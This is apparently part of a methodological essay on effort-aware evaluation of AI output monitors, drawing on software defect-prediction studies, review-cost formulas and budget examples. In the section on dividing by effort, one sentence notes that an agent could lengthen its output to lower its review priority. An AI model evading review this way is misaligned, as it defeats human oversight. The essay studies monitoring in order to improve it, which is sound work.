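If every output took the same time to review, Popt would equal AUROC. Popt corrects AUROC for unequal effort, but like AUROC it averages over all review budgets, including ones that no reviewer has.

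### Good AUROC, no savings

Arisholm and colleagues tried their curve on a Java system at a telecom company. They scored a ranking by dividing the area between its curve and the diagonal by the same area for the best possible order. This cost-effectiveness score is 0 for random order and 1 for the best order. Over the full range of effort, it equals 2 × Popt − 1. They also calculated it for only the first 1%, 5% or 20% of the code.

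They built 112 predictors from different kinds of information about each class (a unit of Java code, usually one file). These are the average results for four kinds.

| Information used | AUROC | Cost-effectiveness, first 20% of code | Cost-effectiveness, all code |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of changes and faults | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| History and code structure | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Code structure | 0.70 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
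| Change in structure since the last release | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The predictors based on code structure had a respectable AUROC but saved no more effort than random order. Arisholm and colleagues suggest that measures of structure, such as the number of methods in a class, mostly reflect its size. Adding these measures to the history left AUROC about the same and cut cost-effectiveness by more than half. The predictors based on changes in structure had the lowest AUROC but did save effort, so somebody choosing between the two sets by AUROC would have picked the set that saved none.

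This is only one system, but its faults were unusually rare for this field. In the training data, 303 of 16,004 class records (about 2%) were faulty, so the data is closer than most defect data to the conditions an output monitor faces.

### Ranking by risk or by risk per minute?

Suppose a reviewer has an hour and can spend it on one output that takes 60 minutes to review and has a 90% chance of being bad, or on six that take 10 minutes each and have a 20% chance each. Reviewing the long output finds 0.9 bad outputs on average, and reviewing the six short ones finds 1.2. In general, a reviewer who wants to find the most bad outputs should start with the outputs that have the highest risk per minute of review.

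Kamei and colleagues compared the two approaches on their eleven projects, measuring effort by the number of lines that a change modifies. With 20% of the effort, reviewing changes in order of the probability from their logistic regression found only 5% of defect-inducing changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones. Reviewing them in random order would have found 20%. The riskiest changes tended to be large, and a large change with a defect counted as one find, the same as a small one.

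They then trained a linear regression to predict defects per modified line directly, and ranked the changes by its output. They left the counts of added and deleted lines out of the inputs because those make up the effort. With the same 20% of the effort, this ranking found 28% of defect-inducing changes in the open-source projects and 43% in the commercial ones, or 35% on average. Popt was 0.55 for open source and 0.69 for commercial. The gain over random order was modest for open source, and part of it may come from how the predictor was tested. The test held out random tenths of the data, so the predictor was trained on changes made later than the ones it was tested on.

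Guo and colleagues found a larger difference using 72 data sets and 16 kinds of classifier, testing each on another project or a later version. With 20% of the effort, a reviewer would find 15% of the defective items when ranking by probability and 59% when ranking by probability per line. Sorting by size alone, smallest first, did about as well as the second method, which has caused a long dispute. But ranking by probability per line also raised the average number of initial false alarms, the good items that a reviewer sees before the first defective one, from about 2 to 13. Reviewers who see 13 false alarms in a row might stop trusting the predictor, although these false alarms tend to be quick to dismiss.

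In the invented organisation, suppose 1,000 of the week's 10,000 outputs take 33 minutes each and the other 9,000 take 3 minutes, which keeps the average at 6. Twenty of the 50 bad outputs are long. At the higher threshold from before, with 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate for both lengths, the flags look like this:

| | Flags | Bad | Precision | Hours to review | Bad outputs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
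| Long outputs | 24 | 14 | 58% | 13.2 | 1.1 |
| Short outputs | 111 | 21 | 19% | 5.6 | 3.8 |

Reviewing every flagged output takes about 19 hours, compared with 13 if each took as long as the average output. A team with only 10 hours would find about 26 bad outputs by starting with the short flagged outputs, but only about 10 by starting with the long ones, even though the long ones are three times as likely to be bad.

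### When dividing by effort goes wrong

The division requires a probability, which many monitors don't produce. Suppose a monitor rates outputs from 1 to 10. An output rated 1 that takes a minute to review gets 1 point per minute, while an output rated 10 that takes 20 minutes gets 0.5, so the output rated 1 is ranked first. But if 50% of outputs rated 10 are bad and only 0.1% of those rated 1 are, reviewing the longer output has 25 times the expected yield of bad outputs per minute. The tester should therefore use labelled outputs to convert ratings to probabilities before dividing.

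Even real probabilities cause trouble when they are close to zero. Guo and colleagues give an example in which a predicted probability changes from 2% to 1%. A classifier's designer would ignore such a small error, but it halves the probability per line and can move a defective item behind a much larger one. Their remedy is to raise every probability p to

p′ = p × (1 − ζ) + ζ,

with ζ set to 0.05, so that no value falls below 5%. This raised average recall at 20% effort slightly, from 59% to 61%.

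That setting would be far too high for rare bad outputs, for which the floor would have to be well below the base rate. In the invented organisation, the average risk is 0.5%. An output with that risk would get a p′ of 5.5%, and one with a risk of 0.1% would get 5.1%. The ranking among such outputs would therefore depend almost entirely on length and hardly at all on the monitor's estimate of risk.

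Ranking by risk per minute can also go wrong when some items are large. Suppose a reviewer has 20 minutes and two outputs, one that takes a minute to review and has a 10% risk, and one that takes 20 minutes and has a 90% risk. The short one comes first because it has more risk per minute, but reviewing it leaves too little time for the long one. The reviewer would have done much better to start with the long one.

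Dividing by effort also treats all bad outputs as equally harmful, as Kamei and colleagues did with defects. A long record of an AI agent's actions may do much more damage than a wrong date in a chat, but ranking by risk per minute leaves it until late because it takes longer to review. An agent or user trying to avoid review could lengthen an output to lower its rank. If the organisation can estimate harm, it should rank by risk × harm / minutes instead.

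### How many studies count effort?

In 2021, Çarka and colleagues searched five leading software engineering journals and examined 152 studies of defect prediction. Only 20 used any effort-aware metric, more than a decade after the early work on the subject. Of those 20, 12 used just one, and seven gave a metric the wrong name, so readers looking for effort-aware results have to check what each study calculated.

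They then measured how much normalising PofB changes the results, using ten classifiers on two industrial and twelve open-source projects. They trained each classifier on earlier releases and tested it on the next one. Dividing probability by size raised PofB10 by 414% on average, PofB20 by 224%, PofB50 by 78% and PofB90 by 11%. The percentages are so high partly because some original scores were very low, but the improvement was statistically significant at every budget.

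Normalising also changed which classifier scored best. The classifier with the best PofB20 also had the best NPofB20 in only 12% of cases, so a team that picked a classifier by PofB20 and then ranked files by risk per line would usually have picked the wrong one. A test should therefore use the same ranking method that reviewers will follow.

Çarka and colleagues also object to using these metrics for single code changes, because a developer who gets a warning right after submitting a change has no list to rank. A monitor that must decide about each output as it arrives has no list either. It can still flag every output whose risk per minute is above a cutoff, chosen so that the flagged outputs fill the week's budget on average, although some weeks will go over. The curve then shows recall at each possible cutoff.

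### Is 20% a sensible budget for AI outputs?

Kamei and colleagues chose a 20% budget because earlier research had found about 80% of defects in about 20% of files. That research measured where the defects were, not how much time reviewers have. When they tried budgets from 10% to 90%, the 10% budget gave the most finds per unit of effort in nine of the eleven projects. They did not try smaller budgets.

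The figure has also been applied to AI output. Dao and colleagues report that with a 20% review budget, their predictor catches 69% of the AI-written pull requests that need the most review. But that budget is the 20% of requests with the most predicted work, so reviewing them would probably take much more than 20% of the total review time.

For the invented organisation, 20% of the effort is 200 hours a week, or five full-time reviewers. Some companies' reviewers look at a far smaller share. The trade publication IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' records over five months and escalated about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts to its safety and security teams. That is at most one record in 10,000, and many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. The share of effort may be higher if the escalated records were long, but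 it would have to be thousands of times higher to reach 20%.

A budget of 20% is also too large to tell good monitors apart when bad outputs are rare. If bad outputs take the average time to review, a reviewer following a perfect ranking finds all 50 of the organisation's bad outputs in 5 hours, which is 0.5% of the effort. In the projects that Kamei and colleagues studied, defective changes were often 5% or more of the total, so finding them all could take a substantial part of the 20% even with a perfect ranking.

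Monitors A and B from the previous section show how much this can matter. A puts most of the bad outputs at the very top, while B spreads them among the top-scoring fifth of the good ones. If every output takes 6 minutes to review, recall at 20% effort is 84% for A and 98% for B. But with 10 hours a week, a reviewer finds 40 bad outputs using A and only two or three using B. Popt is 0.9 for both, so it doesn't distinguish them.

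The ranking of real predictors also changes with the budget, though less dramatically. Çarka and colleagues found that in about 88% of their data sets, no single classifier was best at every budget. In the telecom study by Arisholm and colleagues, logistic regression had the highest average cost-effectiveness for the first 1% and 5% of the code, and a boosted decision tree had the highest for 20% and 100%. Most of those differences were not statistically significant.

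A tester should therefore plot recall against effort on a logarithmic scale and report recall at several small budgets. For the invented organisation, reasonable budgets would be 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 hours, or 0.1% to 10% of the total effort. If the tester needs a single number, the area under the curve up to the largest realistic budget is better than Popt over the full range.

Small budgets make the estimates less certain. One hour covers about ten average outputs, and a single 60-minute output at the top of the list would use the whole hour. With 50 bad outputs a week, each one found or missed changes recall by two percentage points. The tester should average the curve over many weeks and show how much it varies from week to week.

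## Why did sorting by size seem to beat trained predictors?

In 2016, an untrained ranking found more defects for the same effort than the best trained predictor. Within a year, other researchers explained why, and their explanation applies to any evaluation that measures review effort by length.

### A ranking with no training

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction*, used data that Kamei and colleagues had published on six open-source projects. The data included 14 facts about each code change. Like Kamei and colleagues, they left out lines added and lines deleted. For each of the other 12 facts, they ranked the changes from the lowest value to the highest. For example, one ranking put changes by the least experienced developers first, and another put changes to the smallest files first.

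The file-size ranking did best. In tests on later data, a reviewer who followed it would find 43% of the defective changes with 20% of the total review effort, compared with 31% for the regression that Kamei and colleagues had trained to predict defects per line. Earlier research had given a reason to expect a result like this, since it found that small files have more defects per line than large ones. A team could also use the ranking on the first day of a new project, when there are no past defects to learn from.

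### Picking the right ranking

In *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction*, Fu and Menzies repeated the study and looked at each project separately instead of averaging across projects. On each project, two to six of the 12 simple rankings had significantly higher recall than the best trained predictor, and about half had significantly lower recall. A team with no labels could not have checked which ranking was good.

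Fu and Menzies therefore used labels to choose a ranking. Their method, OneWay, tries all 12 rankings on past changes and keeps the one with the best average score. It found 42% of defective changes at 20% effort, almost the same as the file-size ranking and ten percentage points more than the trained regression.

This leaves most of the result unexplained, although they presented it as a refutation. In their own repeat, the file-size ranking had higher median recall than the trained regression on all six projects. Yang, Zhou and colleagues also had a reason to favor file size before seeing any results. The objection is stronger against the other 11 rankings, and against anyone who tries a dozen easily computed scores on a test set and reports the best one.

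Precision was a better clue to why sorting by size seemed to beat trained predictors. Of the changes a reviewer would open, 19% were defective with OneWay and 46% with a random forest, a standard trained classifier.

### More changes for the same number of lines

Huang and colleagues found the cause by counting how many changes reviewers had to open under each method. In the tests on later data, reviewers had to open an average of 516 changes with the file-size ranking and 223 with the trained regression, although both methods used 20% of the lines.

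This is possible because changes vary greatly in size. In the Columba project, a single change modified about 87,000 lines, or 13% of all the lines modified in the project's history. Many other changes modified only a few lines, and some, such as file renames, modified none. Changes to small files tend to be small, so a reviewer who starts with them can open a large share of all changes before reading a fifth of the modified lines.

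Huang and colleagues added two measures that show this. The first is the share of changes inspected. If a project has M changes and a reviewer following a ranking opens m of them before the budget runs out, the share is m / M. The second is initial false alarms, the number of good changes the reviewer opens before the first defective one.

This table gives their averages over the six projects, again at 20% effort. The last two rows show their own method, which the next part explains.

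| Ranking | Recall | Precision | Share of changes inspected | Initial false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained regression | 31% | 20% | 33% | 1 |
| File size, smallest first | 43% | 16% | 60% | 53 |
| Change size, smallest first | 66% | 17% | 86% | 68 |
| CBS+ | 47% | 28% | 33% | 1 |
| CBS+ without its first step | 65% | 18% | 81% | 1 |

About 21% of changes were defective in the average project, so a reviewer who opened changes at random would have a precision of about 21%. The file-size ranking's precision was below the project's defect rate in all six projects, so it was worse than chance at telling defective changes from good ones. It found more defects only because a reviewer using it got through so many changes. The trained regression was also no better than chance at telling them apart, which helps explain why it was easy to beat.

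For Mozilla, the file-size ranking also produced more initial false alarms than random order would. About 5% of Mozilla's changes are defective, so a reviewer going through them in random order would see about 19 good ones before the first defective one. With the file-size ranking, the reviewer would see 137 good ones first. When Huang and colleagues tested on whole projects instead of two months at a time, the figure for Mozilla was 4,911.

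The number of initial false alarms is an unstable measure because it depends on where a single item lands in the ranking. If a defective change comes first, the score is zero, however bad the rest of the list is. The measure also doesn't account for how quickly a reviewer can dismiss each false alarm. It is easy to miscalculate, too: the code for the first version of the study, *Supervised vs unsupervised models* (2017), counted the false alarms before the second defective change instead of the first, an error that Huang and colleagues later corrected.

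Bad outputs are so rare in the invented organisation that someone reviewing outputs in random order would see about 195 false alarms before the first bad one. A tester there should compare that figure with the monitor's median over many weeks.

### Classify first, then sort

CBS+ (short for "classify before sorting") is the method Huang and colleagues proposed instead. It works as follows:

1. Train a logistic regression on past changes to estimate the probability that a change is defective, leaving out the number of lines added and deleted.
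2. Split the new changes into those with a probability of at least 0.5 and those below it.
3. Sort each group by probability divided by lines modified, highest first.
4. Review the riskier group, and move on to the other group only if some of the budget is left.

CBS+ puts the small changes that look harmless after all the risky ones, so they no longer fill up the reviewer's list. It found slightly more defective changes than the file-size ranking, and the reviewer had to open little more than half as many changes. When Huang and colleagues trained CBS+ on five projects and tested it on the sixth, both methods found about 51% of defective changes on average, but the reviewer had to open 36% of all changes with CBS+ and 67% with the file-size ranking. Results varied a lot between projects. CBS+ found 57% of the defective changes in Mozilla, compared with 37% for the file-size ranking, but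 only 29% in Bugzilla, compared with 44%.

*Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Bludau and Pretschner, 2022) describes CBS+ as the best effort-aware method available and reports that another group confirmed this on industrial projects.

However, sorting changes by size, smallest first, has higher recall than CBS+. It finds 66% of the defective changes, and using the trained classifier only to supply the probabilities for the division does no better (65%). If review effort depended only on the number of lines, a team should ignore the classifier and sort by size. Huang and colleagues reject that option because it means opening 86% of all changes, so their case for CBS+ depends on whether opening a change takes effort beyond reading its lines.

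Developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies were asked to compare the time needed to review 30 changes with the time needed to review 10 larger ones, when each set totaled 300 lines. Of the 54 who replied, 37 said the 30 changes would take substantially longer, 6 said the times would be about the same, and 11 said the 10 larger changes would take longer. The majority mentioned opening and closing files, switching between functions, and reading the code around each edit. Those who disagreed mostly said that a big change is harder to understand. These are only opinions, as nobody timed the reviews, but they suggest that small changes take longer to review per line than large ones.

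The burden of opening many changes also depends on how many developers share the work. Huang and colleagues point out that a large group can divide the false alarms among its members, in which case recall may matter more than precision.

CBS+ needs an adjustment when bad outputs are rare. Its classifier trains on equal numbers of defective and good changes, which inflates the probabilities it predicts. If π is the real base rate, balanced training multiplies the odds by about (1 − π) / π. At a base rate of 0.5%, an output with a real risk of 0.5% would get a probability of 50%, and one with a real risk of 50% would get 99.5%. The second output is 100 times as risky but scores only about twice as high, so dividing scores by review minutes would put the safer output first if it took less than half as long to review. The 0.5 cutoff would also put every output with above-average risk into the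 riskier group. A team should convert the scores back to real probabilities before dividing, and choose a cutoff that suits its budget.

Teams can choose that cutoff without labels, because the share of changes inspected depends only on the ranking and the sizes. Huang and colleagues suggest deciding how many changes reviewers can reasonably open and adjusting the cutoff to match. With a cutoff of 0.4 instead of 0.5, CBS+ still required opening fewer changes than the file-size ranking, and its recall was significantly higher.

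### Smallest first and largest first

The same dispute took place over whole files. *Revisiting Supervised and Unsupervised Methods for Effort-Aware Cross-Project Defect Prediction* describes a 2018 study in which Zhou and others tested ManualUp, which ranks the smallest files first, and ManualDown, which ranks the largest first. They found that these rankings did as well as or better than most published predictors trained on other projects. But they took the predictors' scores from the original papers, which had used different set-ups.

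Ni and colleagues reran the comparison on 82 projects in four collections. ManualDown had an AUROC of 0.73 or 0.74 in every collection, while four well-known trained predictors scored between 0.53 and 0.70. Size alone gives a respectable AUROC, but it saves little reading, as Mende and Koschke had found. The larger half of the files contained 72% to 78% of the defective files but also 86% to 93% of the code.

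ManualUp is the same list in reverse, so its AUROC was only about 0.27. Yet it had done well on effort-aware measures. Ni and colleagues compared it with EASC, their adaptation of CBS+ to whole files. With 20% of the lines, the results were:

| Collection | Projects | Recall: ManualUp | Recall: EASC | Share of files inspected: ManualUp | Share of files inspected: EASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEEEM | 5 | 26% | 18% | 69% | 8% |
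| NASA | 12 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 7% |
| PROMISE | 62 | 27% | 17% | 68% | 11% |
| RELINK | 3 | 28% | 33% | 68% | 22% |

ManualUp also produced between 8 and 1,268 initial false alarms on average, compared with between 1 and 6 for EASC.

Ni and colleagues conclude that trained predictors are more promising in practice, but this result is weaker than the one for code changes. In the three largest collections, EASC found about as many defective files as a random order would for the same number of lines. In PROMISE, which has three quarters of the projects, it found significantly fewer than ManualUp. EASC's advantage is that reviewers open far fewer files, so the conclusion again depends on how much effort it takes to open each one.

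### A common baseline

*Toward a consistent performance evaluation for defect prediction models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined 11 defect predictors from two leading journals. The 11 papers had used more than 30 baselines between them, but no baseline or performance measure appeared in all 11. Each paper reported that its predictor beat the baselines its authors had chosen.

Liu and colleagues propose a framework called MATTER, in which every study compares its predictor with the same simple baseline, ONE. ONE sorts the files from largest to smallest, then moves the largest, which together hold 20% of the code, to the end. The reviewer starts with fairly large files, which are more likely to have defects than small ones, and leaves until last the few enormous files that would use up the budget.

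MATTER also requires each comparison to hold some kind of effort equal. If both methods get the same number of files, the tester compares defective files found per unit of code. If both get the same amount of code, the tester compares defective files found per file opened.

How well a ranking by size scores depends heavily on whether effort is measured in code or in files. Among eight methods with the same amount of code to review, ManualUp came first on recall and last on defective files found per file opened. The eight methods ranked in nearly opposite orders on the two measures (rank correlation −0.89). When the methods instead had the same number of files to review, ManualUp had by far the best yield per unit of code, because its files contained so little code. A measure that counts only one kind of effort will favor whichever ranking uses a lot of the other kind.

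Liu and colleagues then compared ONE with four trained predictors on 179 versions of 67 projects. None was better overall. Three found about as many defective files for their effort as ONE did, but took more effort to find the first. The fourth was worse than ONE on most measures. The comparison shows that years of more complicated methods had brought little improvement over a simple sorting rule. It does not show that a predictor trained on a project's own history would also fail to beat ONE, because all four had learned from other projects.

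### Charging for each output opened

Liu and colleagues give a formula for the return on review effort that covers both kinds of cost:

return = defective items found / (a × share of code reviewed + (1 − a) × share of items opened).

Here a is the weight on code. They say that a is hard to determine in practice, so they hold one kind of effort equal instead. But if every review takes a fixed time plus a time proportional to length, then 1 − a is simply the fixed part's share of the time needed to review everything.

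The averages from Huang and colleagues, put into the formula, show how much the fixed part matters. Each figure below is recall divided by the share of total effort used, so a random order scores about 1.

| Ranking | No fixed cost | A third of review time is fixed | Half is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained regression | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| File size, smallest first | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Change size, smallest first | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
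| CBS+ | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Sorting by change size is the best option if review time has no fixed part, but it falls behind CBS+ once the fixed part reaches about 18% of review time. The file-size ranking falls behind the trained regression at about 35%. These thresholds are rough because they come from averages over projects and because the rankings use different amounts of effort once there is a fixed part.

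The same reversal can happen with monitors. Suppose that in the invented organisation, 2 of the average 6 minutes go on opening an output, finding out what the user wanted and recording a decision. The other 4 minutes go on reading and depend on length. Monitor C flags outputs a quarter of the average length, and 7% of its flags are correct. Monitor D flags outputs twice the average length, and 40% of its flags are correct. A tester who measures effort by length alone would charge 1.5 minutes for each of C's flags and 12 minutes for each of D's. The real times are 3 and 10 minutes. With a budget of 10 hours, the results are:

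| | C, charged by length | D, charged by length | C, real time | D, real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per output | 1.5 | 12 | 3 | 10 |
| Outputs reviewed | 400 | 50 | 200 | 60 |
| Bad outputs found | 28 | 20 | 14 | 24 |

The tester would choose C, but the reviewers would find 10 more bad outputs a week with D. If the average review still takes 6 minutes, D is better whenever the fixed part of a review is longer than about 40 seconds, so it doesn't need to be as long as 2 minutes.

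A monitor evaluation should also include sorting by length as a baseline. If reviewing the shortest outputs first does very well, the tester has probably left out part of the review time. Suppose the shortest 5,000 outputs contain 10% of the text and 15 of the 50 bad outputs. If the tester assumes that review time depends only on length, a reviewer with 100 hours can review all 5,000 and find 15 bad outputs. Shortest first therefore beats random review, which would find 5, even though short outputs are less likely to be bad than long ones. When the tester includes the fixed 2 minutes per output, these short outputs take 2.8 minutes each on average, so the reviewer gets through about 2,100 and finds about 6 bad ones.

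The opposite baseline, sorting outputs longest first, is a useful check on AUROC. If longer outputs are more often bad, as may well be true of agent records, length alone could reach an AUROC above 0.7, as file size did for Ni and colleagues. A monitor that scores 0.75 on the same outputs may have learned little besides length.

The right fixed time to assume per output will differ between organisations. A tester can therefore report recall, the number of outputs the reviewer opens, and their total length at each budget. Another organisation can then use its own fixed time per output to work out how many hours the same reviews would take.

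## What does it cost to review one AI output?

Most effort-aware metrics measure size and treat it as effort. Lavazza and colleagues call them "size-aware" instead. A tester who replaces lines of code with words of AI output makes the same assumption, which may be less accurate for AI outputs than for code. A reviewer may need only one quick read to check a long story, but may have to look up three court cases to check a short legal answer.

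### Lines of code and recorded effort

In *Is lines of code a good measure of effort in effort-aware models?*, Shihab, Kamei and colleagues (2013) tested whether lines of code track effort, using four open-source projects whose developers had recorded the effort they spent on bugs. A combination of size, complexity and churn (how much the code had changed) tracked that effort better than lines of code alone.

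Measuring effort in lines hardly changed which files the predictor flagged, but the resulting effort estimates were about 66% lower than the study's best estimate. Work that the best estimate put at 30 hours would be estimated at about 10. Length may therefore be good enough for ordering a review queue, but a team that uses it to decide how many reviewers to hire may end up with about a third of the people it needs.

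The recorded effort was for fixing bugs, though, not for looking for them. *Exploring the relationship between performance metrics and cost saving potential* (2021) therefore treats the result as a warning about lines of code, but not as direct evidence about inspection. Lavazza and colleagues cite the result as evidence about the effort of analyzing code, which is more than the data support.

### When do two effort measures agree?

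Lavazza and colleagues compared lines of code with McCabe complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code and so rises with every branch or loop. They proved that two effort measures can both be right only if they are proportional. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose both measures give the correct effort, at c hours per line and d hours per unit of complexity.
2. A reviewer follows a ranking and stops after k pieces of code, with line counts s₁ to sₖ and complexities m₁ to mₖ. The reviewer has spent one particular number of hours, so both measures must give it: c(s₁ + … + sₖ) = d(m₁ + … + mₖ).
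3. The same holds after k − 1 pieces. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves csₖ = dmₖ.
4. Since k can be any number, every piece has d/c times as many lines as units of complexity.

If any two measures of review effort, such as words and minutes, are not proportional, at least one of them is wrong. For any ranking, there are also budgets at which the reviewer would stop at different places in the list depending on the measure used. The proof doesn't establish how far apart those places are, and recall may not change at all, because the extra items reviewed under one measure could all be good.

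Lavazza and colleagues tested how much the choice of effort measure matters by training a logistic regression on each of eleven NASA projects and changing only that measure. The table shows recall at 20% effort for four of the projects and the average for all eleven.

| Project | Ranked by probability: effort in lines | Effort in complexity | Ranked by probability per line: effort in lines | Effort in complexity |
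|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC3 | 12% | 39% | 26% | 28% |
| PC4 | 15% | 35% | 36% | 55% |
| PC5 | 2% | 5% | 59% | 49% |
| MC1 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 25% |
| Average of eleven | 11% | 20% | 36% | 38% |

Random order would find 20%. On PC3, the same ranking finds much less than that under one effort measure and about twice as much under the other. Ranking by probability per line makes the averages nearly equal, but results for individual projects still change by between −10 and +19 percentage points. Nobody timed any reviews, so the table can't show which measure is closer to the actual review effort.

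The effort of reviewing one output probably depends on what the reviewer does. Lavazza and colleagues cite research that links the effort of reading code mainly to its size and the effort of testing it mainly to its structure. They also trace part of the habit of measuring effort in lines of code to a citation error. Later papers often cite one of Mende and Koschke's early papers in support of using lines, but that paper used McCabe complexity to stand for effort.

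### What takes a reviewer's time

Opening an output takes some time whatever its length, and longer outputs take longer to read. The reviewer then has to check what the output claims. Reading is enough to judge the tone of an email, but not to tell whether a total, a citation or a program is correct.

AI-written code seems to shift reviewers' time from reading to checking. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey in which 239 people ranked eight review activities from most to least time-consuming, once for human-written code and once for AI-written code. With AI-written code, running the code or exploring its behavior rose from an average rank of 6.0 to 4.9, and writing feedback fell by 0.8. Ranks show only the order of the activities, so total review time may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

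There is some evidence that AI-generated code takes more effort to review than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. But a round may take a minute or an hour, so this doesn't show whether they spent more time.

Some outputs also need an expert, whose time costs more. *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (2021) shows how this can change the cheapest plan. In a two-phase legal review, people first label documents in rounds to train a classifier, then review the documents it picks out. In one example where every document cost the same to review, the cheapest plan ran the first phase for 20 rounds and left almost nothing for the second. If first-phase review cost ten times as much per document, perhaps because senior lawyers did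 it, the cheapest plan stopped that phase after 9 rounds and saved 41%.

Finally, somebody may have to repair a bad output. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, estimates the time for a task as

model's time + review time + P(draft not good enough) × repair time.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) goes through the figures for GPT-5. On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. The model took about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its draft to the expert's work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the task from scratch whenever the model's draft isn't preferred, the total averages 360 minutes per task, including 246 minutes of repair. If repairs took no time, the average would be 114 minutes. The true figure depends mostly on the repair time, which nobody measured.

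*Exploring the relationship between performance metrics and cost saving potential* leaves repair out of its cost model. That makes sense for a software defect, which somebody will have to fix eventually anyway. But a wrong answer in a chat takes time to repair only if somebody notices it. A tester should record repair time separately from review time, and count it toward the review budget only if the reviewers do the repairs.

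### A cost formula

A simple estimate of review time for one output is

minutes = a + b × words + c × claims to check,

where a is the fixed time, b the reading time per word, and c the time to check one claim that the reviewer can't judge by reading. The expected cost, including repair, is then

cost = rate × (minutes + P(bad) × repair minutes),

where the rate is 1 for an ordinary reviewer and higher for an expert.

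Suppose the invented organisation's reviews take 2 minutes each, plus a minute for every 200 words and 4 minutes for each claim to check. If an average output has 400 words and half a claim, the average is still 6 minutes. Here are two outputs that are far from average:

| | Words | Claims to check | Minutes, by length alone | Minutes, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short story | 1,000 | 0 | 15 | 7 |
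| Legal answer | 200 | 3 | 3 | 15 |

The story takes about half as long to review as the legal answer, even though it is five times as long. If only a lawyer can check the legal answer, and a lawyer's time costs three times as much as an ordinary reviewer's, reviewing it costs the same as 45 minutes of ordinary review. A 10% chance that the same lawyer would have to spend an hour on repairs would raise the expected cost to that of 63 minutes.

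### Fitting the formula from timed reviews

A team can estimate a, b and c by timing a random sample of reviews and regressing minutes on words and claims. The review software should pause the clock when the reviewer switches to other work. The team needs the word and claim counts before the review starts, because it will later use them to rank outputs that nobody has opened. Another AI model could count the claims.

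The regression should predict the mean review time, not the median, because the mean multiplied by the number of reviews gives the total time. If five reviews take 2, 2, 2, 2 and 22 minutes, the total is 30 minutes, the mean is 6 and the median is 2. Regressions on the logarithm of minutes, a common choice for data like this, will underestimate the total unless the team corrects the estimate.

The team should also assign outputs to reviewers at random while it collects the data. Otherwise the hardest outputs may all go to the fastest expert, and the formula will underestimate the cost of reviewing them.

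If review times have a standard deviation of 12 minutes, timing 200 reviews takes about 20 hours and gives the average review time to within about 1.7 minutes, with 95% confidence. For 10,000 outputs a week, that is a margin of error of about plus or minus 280 hours a week. Halving that margin would take 800 timed reviews.

The longest outputs deserve extra attention because a few of them can largely determine effort-aware scores. This happened in *Bridging Effort-Aware Prediction and Strong Classification* (Guo, Shepperd and Li, 2018), which looked at code changes in six open-source projects. Three quarters of the changes had fewer than 52 lines, but a few had more than 6,000. Across many predictors, a higher AUROC did not go with a higher Popt, the effort-aware score, until Guo and colleagues removed the largest changes, less than 15% of the data. The correlation was then 0.58.

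A team shouldn't exclude its longest outputs from an estimate of review time, since somebody may still have to review them. At a constant speed, 6,000 lines would take 115 times as long as 52 lines, but a reviewer might skim them or send the whole change back. To measure the actual time, the team should include more long outputs in its sample than random sampling would, then give each one less weight in the averages because they are overrepresented.

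A test of a monitor should rank the outputs by predicted minutes and use actual minutes to determine when the budget runs out. Ranking by actual minutes would use information that no team has in advance, and counting predicted minutes against the budget would hide the formula's errors. Lavazza and colleagues point out that effort-aware metrics don't need a formula if the tester has a reliable effort figure for each item.

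### Predicting review effort for AI agents' code

Two 2026 studies tried to predict review effort from what is known when a pull request opens. Neither had data on how long reviews took, so they estimated effort from reviewers' recorded activity on GitHub.

Dao and colleagues added up the reviews and comments on each AI-written pull request and called the top fifth "high cost". They trained boosted decision trees on 35 facts about each request and tested them on later requests. The trees reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for the number of changed lines alone. On repositories not in the training data, the trees reached 0.83 and the number of changed lines 0.65. The trees' predictions also reflected more than size. Among requests that changed between 124 and 324 lines, 50% of the top fifth in the trees' ranking were high cost, compared with 33% of the top fifth when ranked by size.

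The labels have a problem that a better predictor wouldn't solve. About 28% of the requests merged within a minute, so probably nobody read them carefully. They count as low effort, but some may have needed a long review. A monitor trained on such labels could learn to send reviewers away from code that nobody has checked.

In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) used the same public collection of pull requests, but included ones written by people. They trained random forests and gradient-boosted trees to predict the number of review comments and the hours until a pull request merged. The inputs included the length of the description, the number of changed lines and files, the popularity of the repository and the time of day.

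| Predicted quantity | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Review comments | 1 comment | 0.20 |
| Time to merge | 24 hours | 0.12 |

R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain. It is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions, so both results are modest. Pansuriya and colleagues suggest that much of the unexplained variation comes from reviewers' availability, waiting for automated tests, and each team's habits. Time to merge was also available only for requests that merged, so it leaves out requests that were rejected after a lot of review.

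These results are consistent with the AUROC of 0.96, because Dao and colleagues only had to separate the top fifth of requests from the rest, which is easier than predicting the number of comments on each one.

Neither the number of comments nor the time to merge measures how long a reviewer worked. A reviewer can read for an hour and approve without commenting, or leave ten comments about spelling in five minutes. Time to merge also includes nights, weekends and time in the queue. *Studying the Fix-time for Bugs in Large Open Source Projects* (2011) warns of the same problem with the time taken to fix bugs, since an easy bug may wait a long time if its developer is already overloaded. An average error of 24 hours is also 240 times as long as the invented organisation's average review.

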